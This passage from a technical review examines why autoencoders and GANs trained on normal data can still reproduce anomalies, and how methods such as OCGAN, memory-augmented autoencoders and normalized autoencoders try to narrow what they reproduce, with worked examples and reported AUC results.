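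However, the GAN penalty is an average over randomly drawn codes. If one code in 10,000 produces an abnormal image, it has a weight of only one ten-thousandth in that average. A latent search follows the gradient towards the best match, so it may well end at that code. The search can also leave the region that training sampled, though limiting the allowed codes helps with this. One theorem by Bora and colleagues covers only codes within a fixed distance of the origin, and their experiments penalize long codes.

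### Coverage and exclusion can conflict

A model with more capacity usually covers the normal data better, but it may also reproduce more anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues show that this conflict is sometimes unavoidable for linear models. Suppose the normal data lie on the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane. The range of a linear autoencoder has to be flat, so if it contains both axes, it contains the whole plane. The point (1, 1) then scores zero, even though it is a distance of 1 from the nearest normal sample. If all the anomalies lie in that plane, the AUC is 0.5. A one-dimensional range avoids this but can't cover both axes, so normal samples will cause false alarms. Only a nonlinear model can cover the two axes and nothing else.

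The best capacity therefore depends on which condition fails. Yamaç and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with the other digits as anomalies. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUC from 0.866 to 0.893, which suggests that two numbers were too few to cover three kinds of digit. The longer code still let the model reproduce many 1s with little error.

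Denouden and colleagues saw the opposite effect when the digit 2 was the normal class. The AUC fell from 0.900 with a code of four numbers to 0.652 with a code of 798, which is more numbers than the image has pixels. When the digit 1 was the normal class, the AUC stayed above 0.99 at every code length.

A model can also be closer to the anomalies than to the normal data. Yamaç and colleagues tested a large variational autoencoder on photographs, treating clean ones as normal and blurred ones as anomalies. Its average AUC across seven kinds and levels of blur was 0.133, far worse than guessing. The network had trouble reproducing the fine detail that blurring removes. Under the strongest blur, its mean squared error was roughly a ninth of that on clean images. Here $m$ was below $a$, and a perfect search would not have helped.

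### When a poor search helps

Search error is harmful on a normal sample but can help the detector catch an anomaly. If codes are unrestricted, the anomaly at (5, 5) from the earlier example lies exactly in the generator's range. A search that starts at 0.9 and moves the code by 0.1 at each step reaches 1.4 after five steps. The score is still about 5.1, so the detector correctly flags the anomaly. After 41 steps the code reaches 5, the score drops to zero, and the detector wrongly classifies it as normal.

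In this example, a better search makes the detector worse. ADGAN's hypothesis allows for such cases by counting a sample as abnormal if its code is merely hard to find. That could be reasonable if codes for anomalies are consistently harder to find than codes for normal samples. But a sample whose code is hard to find may still be within the generator's range, and the difficulty depends on details of the search such as the starting point and the number of steps. Speeding up the search or adding starting points may therefore change which anomalies the detector finds, even if the generator stays the same.

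### How rarity changes the meaning of a result

Every alarm is right if coverage and the search never fail on normal samples, and every clearance is right if exclusion never fails. If these conditions hold only for most samples, the reliability of alarms and clearances also depends on how many samples are anomalies. Suppose 10,000 samples include 100 anomalies, and the model fails to reproduce 3 per cent of the normal samples, through gaps in coverage or search errors, but reproduces 20 per cent of the anomalies. The test then raises 377 alarms, of which 297 are false.

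The detector raises 297 false alarms on the 9,900 normal samples and 80 correct alarms on the 100 anomalies, so only 21 per cent of its 377 alarms are correct. It raises no alarm on the other 9,623 samples, of which 20 are anomalies.

The same detector looks very different on a benchmark such as CIFAR-10, where one normal class faces nine anomalous ones:

| Anomalies in 10,000 samples | Alarms | Correct alarms | Cleared samples | Anomalies among them |
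|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 377 | 80 (21%) | 9,623 | 20 (0.2%) |
| 9,000 | 7,230 | 7,200 (99.6%) | 2,770 | 1,800 (65%) |

With the same failure rates, a model's alarms can be mostly wrong or almost all right, depending on how common anomalies are. When anomalies are rare, most alarms are wrong and nearly all the samples the model clears are normal. When they are common, almost all alarms are right, but most of the cleared samples are anomalies.

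The share of anomalies among cleared samples in the first row is low largely because 99 per cent of the samples were normal to begin with. The detector reduces the risk that a cleared sample is anomalous from one in 100 to about one in 480, which may not be enough when the anomaly is a cracked part in an aircraft engine.

In the example, reducing failures on normal samples would raise the share of correct alarms more than perfect exclusion would. Perfect exclusion would remove all 20 misses but raise the share only from 21 to 25 per cent. Cutting the failures on normal samples from 3 to 0.3 per cent would raise it to about 73 per cent and leave the misses unchanged.

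### The distance has to register the abnormality

All the quantities above depend on the distance $d$. If the distance gives little weight to whatever is wrong with an anomalous sample, $m$ will be small even when no code produces that sample. In the MNIST test by Bora and colleagues, an error of 0.005 per pixel adds up to about 3.9 over the 784 pixels of an intact digit. One stray white pixel on a black background adds at most 1. If the scores of intact digits vary by more than this, the detector can't reliably find the stray pixel, although the generator may never produce one.

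A distance can also exaggerate harmless differences. Salehi and colleagues note that a one-pixel shift can produce a high loss even when the reconstruction is otherwise perfect. This raises $a$ in the threshold condition and causes false alarms.

Some anomalies leave no difference to measure. Bauer's method replaces irregular regions of an image with content that fits their surroundings, but Bauer concedes that it can leave logical anomalies untouched, where every part looks ordinary but the whole breaks a rule. A package with two flawless left gloves might be an example.

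### Outside the range is not the same as improbable

A sample can score high without being improbable under the model, or be improbable and still score low. Suppose that the codes in the diagonal example follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The generator then produces a code of 5 or more about once in 3.5 million draws. The point (5, 5) is extremely improbable, but it scores zero because it lies in the generator's range.

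Shannon notes that a generator with a low-dimensional range assigns a probability density of zero to essentially every natural image, even normal images close enough to the range to pass the reproduction test. Shannon proposes adding random noise inside the generator and to its output, which gives every possible image some probability. But if the search could choose the noise as well as the code, the generator could match any image exactly, and finding a code for a sample would no longer be evidence that the sample is normal.

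Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, make the relation precise. Near the reproduction of $x$, they treat the curved range as flat and describe the sample by its position along the surface, $w_\parallel$, and its displacement away from it, $w_\perp$. If the two are independent, the probability density factorises:

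$$p(x) = p_\parallel(w_\parallel)\; p_\perp(w_\perp).$$

The first factor depends on how often the generator produces samples in that part of the range. The reconstruction error affects only the second factor, which Pidhorskyi and colleagues regard as noise. A detector that uses only the reconstruction error therefore ignores the first factor, so (5, 5) can pass as normal.

Researchers disagree about whether a rare sample should count as an anomaly. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) defines an outlier as a sample in a region of low probability density, and argues that the reconstruction error should therefore ideally rise as the density of the training data falls. Bauer wants to distinguish anomalies from improbable samples, because a detector based on probability tends to flag samples that are rare but normal. For example, a harmless variation in anatomy that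 occurs in one person in 10,000 is improbable, but a doctor looking for disease would not want the detector to flag it.

If an anomaly is a sample from a different process, Bauer's position is more natural, since rarity alone doesn't make a sample abnormal. But its advantage depends on the model covering rare normal samples, which it is likely to cover least well. The model may have trained on only a handful of them, or none, and the detector will flag any that the model can't reproduce.

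## The view that models trained on normal data also reproduce anomalies

Training on normal data leaves a model free to reproduce other things as well.

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* describes how the CMS Collaboration at CERN trained an autoencoder on simulated jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, from known processes to flag jets that contain invisible dark matter. A standard autoencoder failed because it rebuilt many of the unusual jets too well, which CMS calls outlier reconstruction. This is known to happen when an anomaly is simpler than the training data, as with the blurred photographs that scored as more normal than sharp ones.

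### Perfect reproductions far from the data

Bouman and Heskes begin with PCA, for which they can prove the failure. Subtract the mean from the training data, and let the columns of a matrix $V$ be the $d$ directions along which the data vary most, each of length one and at right angles to the others. PCA gives a sample $x$, written as a row of numbers, the code $xV$ and the reproduction $xVV^\top$. Now choose any code $c$ and let $a = cV^\top$. Since $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix,

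$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a.$$

The model reproduces $a$ exactly, so $a$ has a score of zero. The proof puts no limit on the size of $c$, so Bouman and Heskes can start at the edge of the data and move $a$ outward, as far as they like from every training sample, without changing its score.

Suppose two-dimensional data scatter around the line through the origin and (0.6, 0.8), within a few units of the origin, and PCA keeps only that direction. A training sample at (0.7, 0.7) has the code 0.98 and the reproduction (0.59, 0.78), so its squared error is about 0.02. The point (600, 800) has the code 1,000 and an error of zero, so the detector ranks it as more normal than the training sample.

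Linear autoencoders have the same weakness. At the optimum, the encoder multiplies the sample by $VC$, where $C$ is some invertible matrix, and the decoder multiplies the code by $C^{-1}V^\top$. The product is again $VV^\top$, because $C$ and $C^{-1}$ cancel.

The proof shows that such anomalies exist, but not that they are common. A random sample from a high-dimensional space has practically no chance of lying exactly in the subspace. Pixel values also have fixed limits, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training images. The danger is greater for measurements without such limits. Suppose a machine's temperature, pressure and vibration rise together with its load. A severe overload could raise all three along the same line, far past anything in the training data, and a linear detector would score the overload as normal.

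Most autoencoders are not linear, but many are nearly linear away from the training data. They are usually built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is linear on either side of its switching point. Bouman and Heskes argue that a sample moving away from the data eventually passes the last of these points. After that, no unit switches on or off, and the whole network behaves like a single linear map. If the encoder and decoder still match in that region, the network reconstructs samples there too.

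One simple dataset shows exactly how a model trained only on normal data can also reproduce anomalies. If all normal samples lie on the diagonal, a small ReLU autoencoder can learn to reconstruct them perfectly using units that stay active along the rest of the diagonal. It then also reconstructs anomalies like (5, 5) and points much further along the diagonal.

They also trained small ReLU networks on 100 points from a two-dimensional bell curve. They found an area well outside the data where the network rebuilt points almost perfectly, with a lower error than in much of the area where the normal data lay. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched exactly, so the error rose, but it stayed low enough to be a problem. Networks trained on points around a parabola rebuilt points almost perfectly over even larger areas, and using a deeper network did not remove these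 areas.

The sigmoid, an older activation function, flattens out for very large and very small inputs, so it can't continue a straight line indefinitely. A sigmoid autoencoder trained on a single cluster worked well, and its low-error area ended roughly where the data ended. With two clusters, the units that rebuilt one cluster overlapped with those that rebuilt the other, and a band of low error appeared between the clusters. Many points in the band had a lower error than a good part of the normal data, though none had a lower error than all of it. Sigmoid networks therefore fail less severely than ReLU networks, but they are harder to train when they have many layers, and ReLU is now more common.

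### A non-digit that beats every training image

Bouman and Heskes then looked for the same failures in a convolutional autoencoder, the standard type for images. They trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, with a two-dimensional latent space that was small enough to search on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed the image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error.

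They found a patch of very low error at the code (−4.2, −5.2), away from the codes of the training digits. The decoded image there has some features of the training digits but isn't recognisable as any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. (These are probably sums over the 784 pixels, since an average over pixel values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1.) Any threshold low enough to flag this image would also flag every 4, 5 and 7 in the training set.

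A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, failed as the sigmoid experiment had suggested. A very small patch of the latent space, where the codes of the two digits meet, decoded to a mixture of a 0 and a 1. The network reconstructed this image with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the training image it reconstructed best.

The size of these gaps is a little misleading. The decoder produced both images, so they lie exactly in the network's range, and their low error shows only that the encoder can recover nearly the same code. A handwritten digit has details that two numbers can't describe, so its error can't be close to zero. A tidy 4 produced by the decoder might also have a lower error than every handwritten 4. The comparison still refutes the claim that a low error guarantees normality.

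A constructed non-digit that this network rebuilds almost perfectly is weak evidence of how often a detector will miss real anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues tested a reproduction of the network, with a two-number code, and its AUC was 0.866. The same kind of model can therefore rebuild a constructed non-digit almost perfectly and still rank most real anomalies correctly.

Bouman and Heskes also report that whether the problem appeared depended on which digits they chose as normal and on the random seed that set the network's initial weights. In some runs, a low-error region vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One suspicious region in the 0-and-1 network turned out to contain slanted 1s, which were unusual but normal, so a user would want the network to reproduce them.

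They see this inconsistency as more reason for concern, because a detector can look reliable and still have such a region. Someone with only normal data has no anomalies to test it on. They advise searching the latent space for badly formed samples with a low error before using a detector. A grid search is enough when the code has two numbers, and they suggest a gradient search for longer codes. A person still has to judge whether each sample found is a strange digit or no digit at all.

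### Join blindness

Yamaç and colleagues explain geometrically the mixtures that appear between kinds of normal data. They treat each kind, such as the 4s or the 7s, as a flat subspace, at least approximately and over short distances. The *union* of these subspaces contains the samples belonging to at least one kind. Their *join*, or linear span, contains everything that can be made by scaling and adding samples of different kinds. In the earlier example with normal data on two axes, the union is the pair of axes and the join is the whole plane. An image that blends a 0 and a 1 at half strength lies in the join but usually not in the union.

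A detector has *join blindness* if its range fills the join, so that it gives a zero score to anomalies inside the join but outside the union. Linear autoencoders can't avoid this if their range covers every kind of normal data, as in the example of the two axes.

The researchers checked this on artificial data, with normal samples on two lines and anomalies in the plane between them. They tested two autoencoders, each with a two-number code. The linear one had an average error of 0.143 on new normal samples and 0.136 on anomalies, for an AUC of 0.456. The ReLU one had an average error of 0.244 on normal samples and 1.624 on anomalies, for an AUC of 1.000. Non-linear networks can therefore avoid join blindness. Ordinary training was enough in this simple case, but the training loss doesn't guarantee this result.

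Their MNIST results are less clear-cut. With 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, they set the threshold on reconstruction error so that only about 3 per cent of a separate set of normal images exceeded it. The network flagged 96.5 per cent of the 2s and 87.6 per cent of the 8s, but only 12.3 per cent of the 1s and 10.1 per cent of the 9s. Yamaç and colleagues attribute the missed 1s to join blindness.

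A simpler explanation may be that 1s and 9s look like normal digits. A 7 without its bar is close to a 1, and a 9 with an open top is close to a 4. The researchers' remedy trains the network to push its reproductions away from distorted inputs. As part of this remedy, they also measured how much a further network changed each latent code, and this second score helps to tell the explanations apart. It flagged 57.6 per cent of the 1s but only 4.9 per cent of the 9s. The codes of many 1s therefore differed from those of normal digits, as expected under join blindness, but resemblance seems the better explanation for the 9s.

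Yamaç and colleagues attribute both of the failures that Bouman and Heskes describe to an overly broad range. Strictly, though, join blindness covers only the failures between kinds of data. A subspace extends without limit, so if a single kind of data lies on the diagonal, its subspace contains (5, 5), and so does the union.

### The dispute over copying

Another explanation is that the network copies its input, which bottlenecks are meant to prevent. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) named this the "identical shortcut". The paper's method was meant to inspect all 15 kinds of product in MVTec-AD with a single model, where earlier methods had trained a separate model for each.

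They trained three common types of network to reconstruct image features that a fixed, pretrained network had extracted from the photographs. As training went on, the reconstruction loss became extremely small. Detection improved at first and then got much worse. Pictures made from the reconstructed features showed the defects intact.

The group explains the shortcut with a single layer that computes $y = xw + b$, where $w$ is a square weight matrix and $b$ a list of constants. Training pushes $y$ towards $x$ on normal samples. One easy way to achieve this is for $w$ to approach the identity matrix and $b$ zero, but the layer then reproduces defective samples just as well as normal ones.

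When You et al. trained a separate network of the simplest type for each product, detection kept improving as the loss fell. They conclude that training one network on all 15 products makes it more prone to copying its input, because copying is much easier than learning what the different products look like. Stopping training when detection peaks could avoid the worst of this, but they point out that finding the peak requires anomalies.

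Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, call the explanation erroneous because it ignores the length of the latent code. Suppose a layer of $D$ numbers feeds a code of $d$ numbers, which another layer expands to $D$ numbers again. If both steps are linear, with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, exact copying requires

$$W_1 W_2 = I,$$

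where $I$ is the identity matrix with $D$ rows and columns. This is a system of $D^2$ equations with $2Dd$ unknown weights. Cai and colleagues conclude that it has no solution if $d$ is less than $D/2$, so a sufficiently short code prevents copying.

Their conclusion is right, and a standard fact about matrices strengthens it. The rank of $W_1W_2$ can't exceed $d$, while the identity matrix has rank $D$, so a network can't copy every input exactly when $d$ is less than $D$. But a network can miss anomalies without copying every input. The PCA model that rebuilt (600, 800) compressed each sample from two numbers to one, so it couldn't copy every input, yet it rebuilt that extreme anomaly perfectly. Bouman and Heskes make the same reply with their MNIST networks. Those networks used a code of two numbers, far below Cai's limit, so copying every input can't have caused their failures.

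Cai and colleagues in fact concede that networks with short codes still rebuild some lesions, which they put down to the networks' ability to generalise. They recommend a code that carries just enough information for normal images and no more. To test this, they varied the code length on two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain scans. The AUC changed as follows:

| Numbers in the code | RSNA (X-ray) | VinDr-CXR (X-ray) | Brain Tumor (MRI) | BraTS2021 (MRI) |
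|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Here $D$ was 1,024, so every code in the table is short enough to rule out copying under Cai's proof. The AUC still varied by 0.12 or more on three of the four datasets. Something other than exact copying made the longer codes worse on X-rays.

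The best length also differed greatly between datasets. Four numbers were best for both sets of X-rays, but on the Brain Tumor scans they gave an AUC 0.163 lower than 32 numbers did. Cai and colleagues chose the best length using test results that included anomalies, a practice they call undesirable.

Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, challenge the assumption that an autoencoder without a bottleneck will learn to copy its input. They removed the bottleneck in two ways, by making the code at least as long as the input and by adding skip connections, which bypass the code by carrying information directly from the encoder to the decoder. The networks still didn't learn to copy. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the non-linear layers and the usual training procedure make exact copying hard to learn, even when the design allows it.

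Some of these networks detected anomalies better than networks with a bottleneck. With CIFAR photographs as the normal data and SVHN photographs of house numbers as the anomalies, the best model without a bottleneck had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.696 for the best model with one. Nearly all of the gain came from the skip connections, since a longer code alone made little difference. But when clothing was the normal data and handwritten digits were the anomalies, skip connections lowered the AUC of a plain autoencoder from 0.986 to 0.912.

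Newer medical results are much less favourable to networks without a bottleneck. Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*, trained a large autoencoder with skip connections and tested it on seven medical datasets. With no limit on the information reaching the decoder, its mean AUC was 0.590. When they limited that information only by adding random noise to every latent number, the mean rose to 0.805. Both versions had a latent code of 32,768 numbers, which is more than the 16,384 pixels in a greyscale image of the size they used. The number of values in a code is therefore a poor measure of how much the decoder can copy.

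These two studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of anomaly. House numbers differ from CIFAR photographs across the whole image, so a network that copies imperfectly can still reproduce them less accurately. A lesion may take up only a small part of an otherwise ordinary scan, and a rough copy is enough to preserve it. *Unified Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Matching Cost Filtering* (2025) shows a similar case from manufacturing, where a small hole in a hazelnut left only a weak residual because it remained visible in the reproduction.

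Researchers who build detectors for many products at once still treat the shortcut as a problem. *BoRAD* (2026) gives the same reason as You and colleagues, that a broader range of normal data makes the model more likely to copy its input. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) uses a narrow bottleneck to prevent copying, but adds that this isn't enough, because detection requires a larger error on anomalies than on normal samples. Much of the dispute comes from using one name for two kinds of copying. Cai and colleagues are right that a bottleneck prevents exact copying of every input, but a detector fails if the network copies the defects it is supposed to find.

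### Cats and cars from a generator of faces

All of these failures involve autoencoders without the protection that a GAN gets from its discriminator. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) put that protection to an unusually hard test, although they were interested in photo editing, not anomalies. They took StyleGAN, a GAN trained only on photographs of human faces, and searched its latent space for codes that would reproduce other pictures.

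The search works like AnoGAN's but runs for 5,000 steps instead of 500 and takes up to seven minutes per image. Its loss adds the squared pixel differences between the two images to the differences between their VGG-16 features. VGG-16 is a network trained to classify photographs. The test set had 25 images of faces, cats, dogs, paintings and cars.

The generator reproduced all five kinds. Abdal and colleagues describe the cats, dogs, paintings and cars as slightly worse than the faces but still of relatively high quality. They ran each search from two starting points, the code of the average face and a random code, and recorded the final loss and the distance between the final code and that of the average face:

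| Images | Loss, average start | Distance, average start | Loss, random start | Distance, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.309 | 30.67 | 0.351 | 35.60 |
| Cats | 0.752 | 70.86 | 0.740 | 70.97 |
| Dogs | 0.922 | 74.78 | 0.845 | 75.14 |
| Cars | 1.390 | 82.53 | 1.269 | 82.60 |
| Paintings | 3.530 | 103.61 | 3.451 | 105.29 |

(The losses are in units of 100,000.)

The result clearly contradicts the strict claim that an anomaly has no matching code, but it is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that anomalies leave larger residuals. With the average face as the starting point, the mean loss for cats was 2.4 times that for faces, and the mean loss for paintings was more than 11 times that for faces. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the category averages in the table, but it is uncertain whether it would separate the individual images, because the table gives only averages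 and the sample is tiny.

A defender of the GAN test can also object to the latent space that Abdal and colleagues used. StyleGAN turns a random code $z$ of 512 numbers into another code $w$ of the same length, which normally controls all 18 layers of the generator. Searches for $z$ or $w$ did not give reasonable results, so the group allowed a different $w$ for each layer, which raised the number of adjustable values from 512 to 9,216. Most of these combinations would never occur in ordinary generation, so the discriminator had little chance to penalise the images they produce. On this view, the experiment shows what the generator can produce from codes that a careful detector would exclude.

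This defence, limiting the detector to the original codes, might exclude cats, but the detector would probably also fail to reproduce many real faces. Abdal and colleagues report that embedding images in the original spaces is difficult in general, and their earlier attempts with other GANs had produced faces that no longer looked like the same person. Even the enlarged code is much smaller than the image, since an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million colour values, more than 300 times as many as the code. When the group replaced the trained weights with random ones, the results were much worse, so the extra numbers alone don't explain the cats. Training on faces had taught the generator edges, colours and textures that are also useful for drawing other things.

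A better defense of the method is that a detector could reject images whose codes are too far from the average face, even when the generator reproduces them well. Codes for cats, dogs, cars and paintings were more than twice as far from the average face as codes for real faces were. The faces formed a cluster, with the other images scattered around it. When Abdal and colleagues blended the codes of two images of different kinds, outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate pictures. They suspect that the early layers still produce something like a face and that the later layers cover it. They conclude that the generator can reproduce any type of image, but that only the codes for faces are meaningful.

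The choice of loss also mattered. When the search used only pixel differences, as ADGAN does, the reproductions of non-faces drifted towards the average face. A detector needs this kind of drift, because the residual then contains whatever is not a face, but the same loss also blurred the details of real faces. The success with cats didn't carry over well to other generators, as StyleGANs trained on cars, cats or bedrooms reproduced the test images much less well.

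In the same paper, Abdal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on faces with parts removed, which may be more worrying for anomaly detection than the cats. Many real anomalies are ordinary objects with something missing or damaged, so this experiment is closer to actual use. If the generator had learned that faces have noses, the search should have put a missing nose back, and the difference would have revealed the defect. Instead, it reproduced the face without the nose. The group notes that the latent space doesn't force the result to be a complete face.

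The losses for these damaged faces ranged from 0.233 to 0.311, compared with 0.204 for the intact face. Ordinary faces in the main test averaged 0.309, so a face without eyes or a mouth, at 0.233, scored as more normal than the average ordinary face. The distance between codes helped less here than it had with cats. The damaged faces were between 34.9 and 39.6 from the average face, compared with 29.2 for the intact face and about 71 for cats. A distance limit that easily rejects a cat could therefore accept a face without a nose.

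## The view that the range can be narrowed to normal data

Several groups accept that a model trained only to reproduce normal data will also reproduce some anomalies. They change the training so that the model also learns what not to reproduce. Because they have no anomalies to train on, each method needs a substitute for them, and how well the method works depends largely on where that substitute comes from.

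### From one 8 to another

In *OCGAN* (2019), Perera, Nallapati and Xiang showed that an autoencoder trained only on the digit 8 also rebuilt 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s well. To see why, they took the codes of two different 8s, moved in small steps from one code to the other and decoded each step. Some of the decoded images looked like 1s. Ordinary training had not constrained the codes in between. When the network received a real 1, the encoder mapped it to one of those codes and the decoder output a 1.

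Autoencoders trained on simple shapes, such as 0s or 1s, usually detect other digits well. Training on 8s causes more trouble because a latent space that can represent every way of writing an 8 can also represent parts of many other digits.

Perera and colleagues wanted every code in the latent space to decode to an 8. This requires a bounded space, so their encoder ends in a tanh function, which keeps each number in the code between −1 and 1. In the diagonal example, a limit like this prevents the generator from producing the point (5, 5).

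The codes of real 8s must also fill this box, because otherwise parts of it would represent no 8s. A discriminator compares the codes of real 8s with codes drawn uniformly from the box, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. A second discriminator compares real 8s with images decoded from random codes, as in an ordinary GAN, and the decoder learns to make these images indistinguishable from real 8s.

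Some codes still gave bad images. A network trained on 9s turned one random code into something like a 0. The box has too many dimensions for random draws to reach all of it. OCGAN therefore goes looking for bad codes during training:

1. Train a separate classifier to distinguish reproductions of real normal images from images decoded from random codes.
2. Draw some random codes and decode them.
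3. Move each code five small steps in the direction that makes the classifier more confident that the image is not normal.
4. Train the decoder to produce normal-looking images from the codes found in this way.

This search is roughly the reverse of AnoGAN's, since it looks for the codes that produce the least normal images. In one example, a code that first decoded to a 2 decoded to something like a 7 after the five steps. A shorter code would be easier to sample thoroughly, but Perera and colleagues rejected that option because the network would lose detail it needs for normal images.

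They measured what each part contributed on MNIST, with one digit at a time as the normal class:

| Version | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 0.957 |
| With the discriminator for codes | 0.959 |
| With both discriminators | 0.971 |
| With the search for bad codes | 0.975 |

Two-thirds of the gain came from the discriminator for images. The search for bad codes added only 0.004, and Perera and colleagues give no spread across repeated runs, so that last gain may be partly luck. Even without the discriminators and the search, their network scored far above another autoencoder in the comparison, which averaged 0.877. Most of OCGAN's lead over that autoencoder therefore came from something else.

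OCGAN reached 0.939 with 8 as the normal digit, compared with 0.740 for the other autoencoder and 0.923 for a variational autoencoder. It averaged only 0.657 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Perera and colleagues concluded that the method works best when each image shows a single concept.

### Rebuilding from stored patterns

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, restrict what reaches the decoder instead. Their memory-augmented autoencoder, MemAE, stores a fixed number of learned codes, 100 for MNIST and 2,000 for surveillance video. The decoder never receives the sample's own code $z$. It receives a weighted average of the stored codes $m_i$ that resemble it:

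$$\hat z = \sum_i w_i m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(z, m_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z, m_j))}.$$

The stored codes change during training along with the rest of the network and come to represent typical patterns in the normal data. They stay fixed after training. When Gong and colleagues gave a 9 to a network trained on 5s, it produced a 5 similar in shape to the 9, which left a large residual.

Averaging many stored codes would defeat the purpose, because a complicated enough mixture of normal patterns can come close to an anomaly. The formula above tends to produce such mixtures, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times another. With 100 stored codes, even a perfect match gets a weight of at most 7 per cent.

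Gong and colleagues therefore set all weights below a threshold to zero and rescale the rest. If four stored codes have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.25, only the first two remain, with new weights of 0.57 and 0.43. A small penalty during training also favours concentrated weights.

On MNIST, the AUC rose from 0.962 for a plain autoencoder to 0.973 with the memory and 0.975 with the threshold and penalty as well. The group also tested three sets of surveillance video, in which the anomalies included vehicles among pedestrians, fighting and chasing:

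| Method | UCSD-Ped2 | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.917 | 0.810 | 0.697 |
| Memory, all weights kept | 0.929 | 0.821 | 0.688 |
| Memory, small weights removed | 0.941 | 0.833 | 0.712 |

The gains are small but consistent. On ShanghaiTech, which covers 13 scenes, a model whose memory kept all its weights did worse than one with no memory. This supports the case against broad mixtures.

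Because the weights are positive and add up to one, the decoder can't receive a code far outside the region the stored codes enclose, but it can receive one halfway between two of them. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) points out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9, so a memory of 4s and 7s might still rebuild a 9.

They also object that the memory limits how well the network generalises, which can leave a large error on normal samples. A sample that is unusual but normal may not resemble any mixture of a few stored codes, and the detector would then raise a false alarm. Gong and colleagues found that the AUC on UCSD-Ped2 was stable once the memory was large enough. This suggests that the limit did little harm there, although an AUC doesn't show how the rarest normal samples were scored.

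### Raising the error on the model's own samples

Yoon and colleagues take their substitute anomalies from the model itself. Their normalized autoencoder turns the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ into a probability density,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\exp(-\ell(x)/T),$$

where $T$ is a constant and $\Omega$ is whatever number makes the total probability equal to one. Samples with a low error have a high density. Since the total is fixed, any region far from the data where the network has a low error takes up probability that the training samples could have had. Training the network to make its training samples as probable as possible therefore also raises the error elsewhere.

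Each training step lowers the error on real normal samples and raises it on samples drawn from $p$. If the network reconstructs an anomaly well, the anomaly has a high density under $p$, so it should turn up among the drawn samples, and training then raises its error. Once $p$ matches the distribution of the normal data, the two effects cancel out.

Drawing the samples is the hard part. The usual procedure starts from some point and takes many small steps towards lower error, adding a little random noise each time. A common shortcut starts at the training samples and takes only a few steps. Because it never gets far from the data, a distant region of low error can remain after training.

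Yoon and colleagues instead start their search in the latent space. They move through the codes towards one whose decoded image the network rebuilds well, then continue the search from that image. Bouman and Heskes recommend a similar search as a check before anyone uses a detector. Yoon and colleagues run theirs throughout training, and training then corrects what the search finds.

To test this, the group treated nine digits as normal and held out the tenth as the anomaly. This is harder than the usual protocol because nine digits between them contain most of the strokes needed to draw the tenth. All three networks in the table have the same architecture, and the last two differ in where they start drawing samples:

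| Held-out digit | Plain autoencoder | Normalized, start at training samples | Normalized, start in latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.098 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.661 | 0.656 | 0.949 |
| 7 | 0.542 | 0.537 | 0.975 |
| 9 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.934 |
| Average of all ten | 0.677 | 0.679 | 0.955 |

The last column is strong evidence that training can exclude anomalies that a plain autoencoder rebuilds. This depends heavily on the search, since the same loss with a poor starting point gained almost nothing (middle column). The method also worked on photographs, raising the AUC from 0.175 to 0.920 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies.

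The CMS Collaboration's later paper *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* reports that training with this method is numerically unstable, requires ad hoc fixes and can still produce a network that rebuilds anomalies well. The loss is the difference between the average error on the training data and the average error on the model's samples, and these averages can match even when the samples lie far from the data. CMS instead trains the network to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the data and the samples, which depends on where the samples lie, and reports stable training and better detection of unusual jets.

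### Push-pull training

Yamaç and colleagues make their substitute anomalies by altering normal samples. Take a normal sample $x$, add a deliberate change $e$ such as noise, and call the result $\tilde x = x + e$. If $f$ maps a sample to its reproduction, the push-pull loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = d(f(\tilde x), x) + \max\bigl(0,\; \alpha\, d(\tilde x, x) - d(f(\tilde x), \tilde x)\bigr).$$

The first term pulls the reproduction of the altered sample towards the original. The second pushes the reproduction away from the altered sample until the distance between the two is at least $\alpha$ times the size of the change. Yamaç and colleagues add this loss to the usual reconstruction loss on unaltered samples.

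In the diagonal example, suppose the normal point (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.3, 0.7), a change of 0.28, and $\alpha$ is 1. A network that copies its input has a loss of 0.28 for each term, or about 0.57 in total, while one that returns (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of zero.

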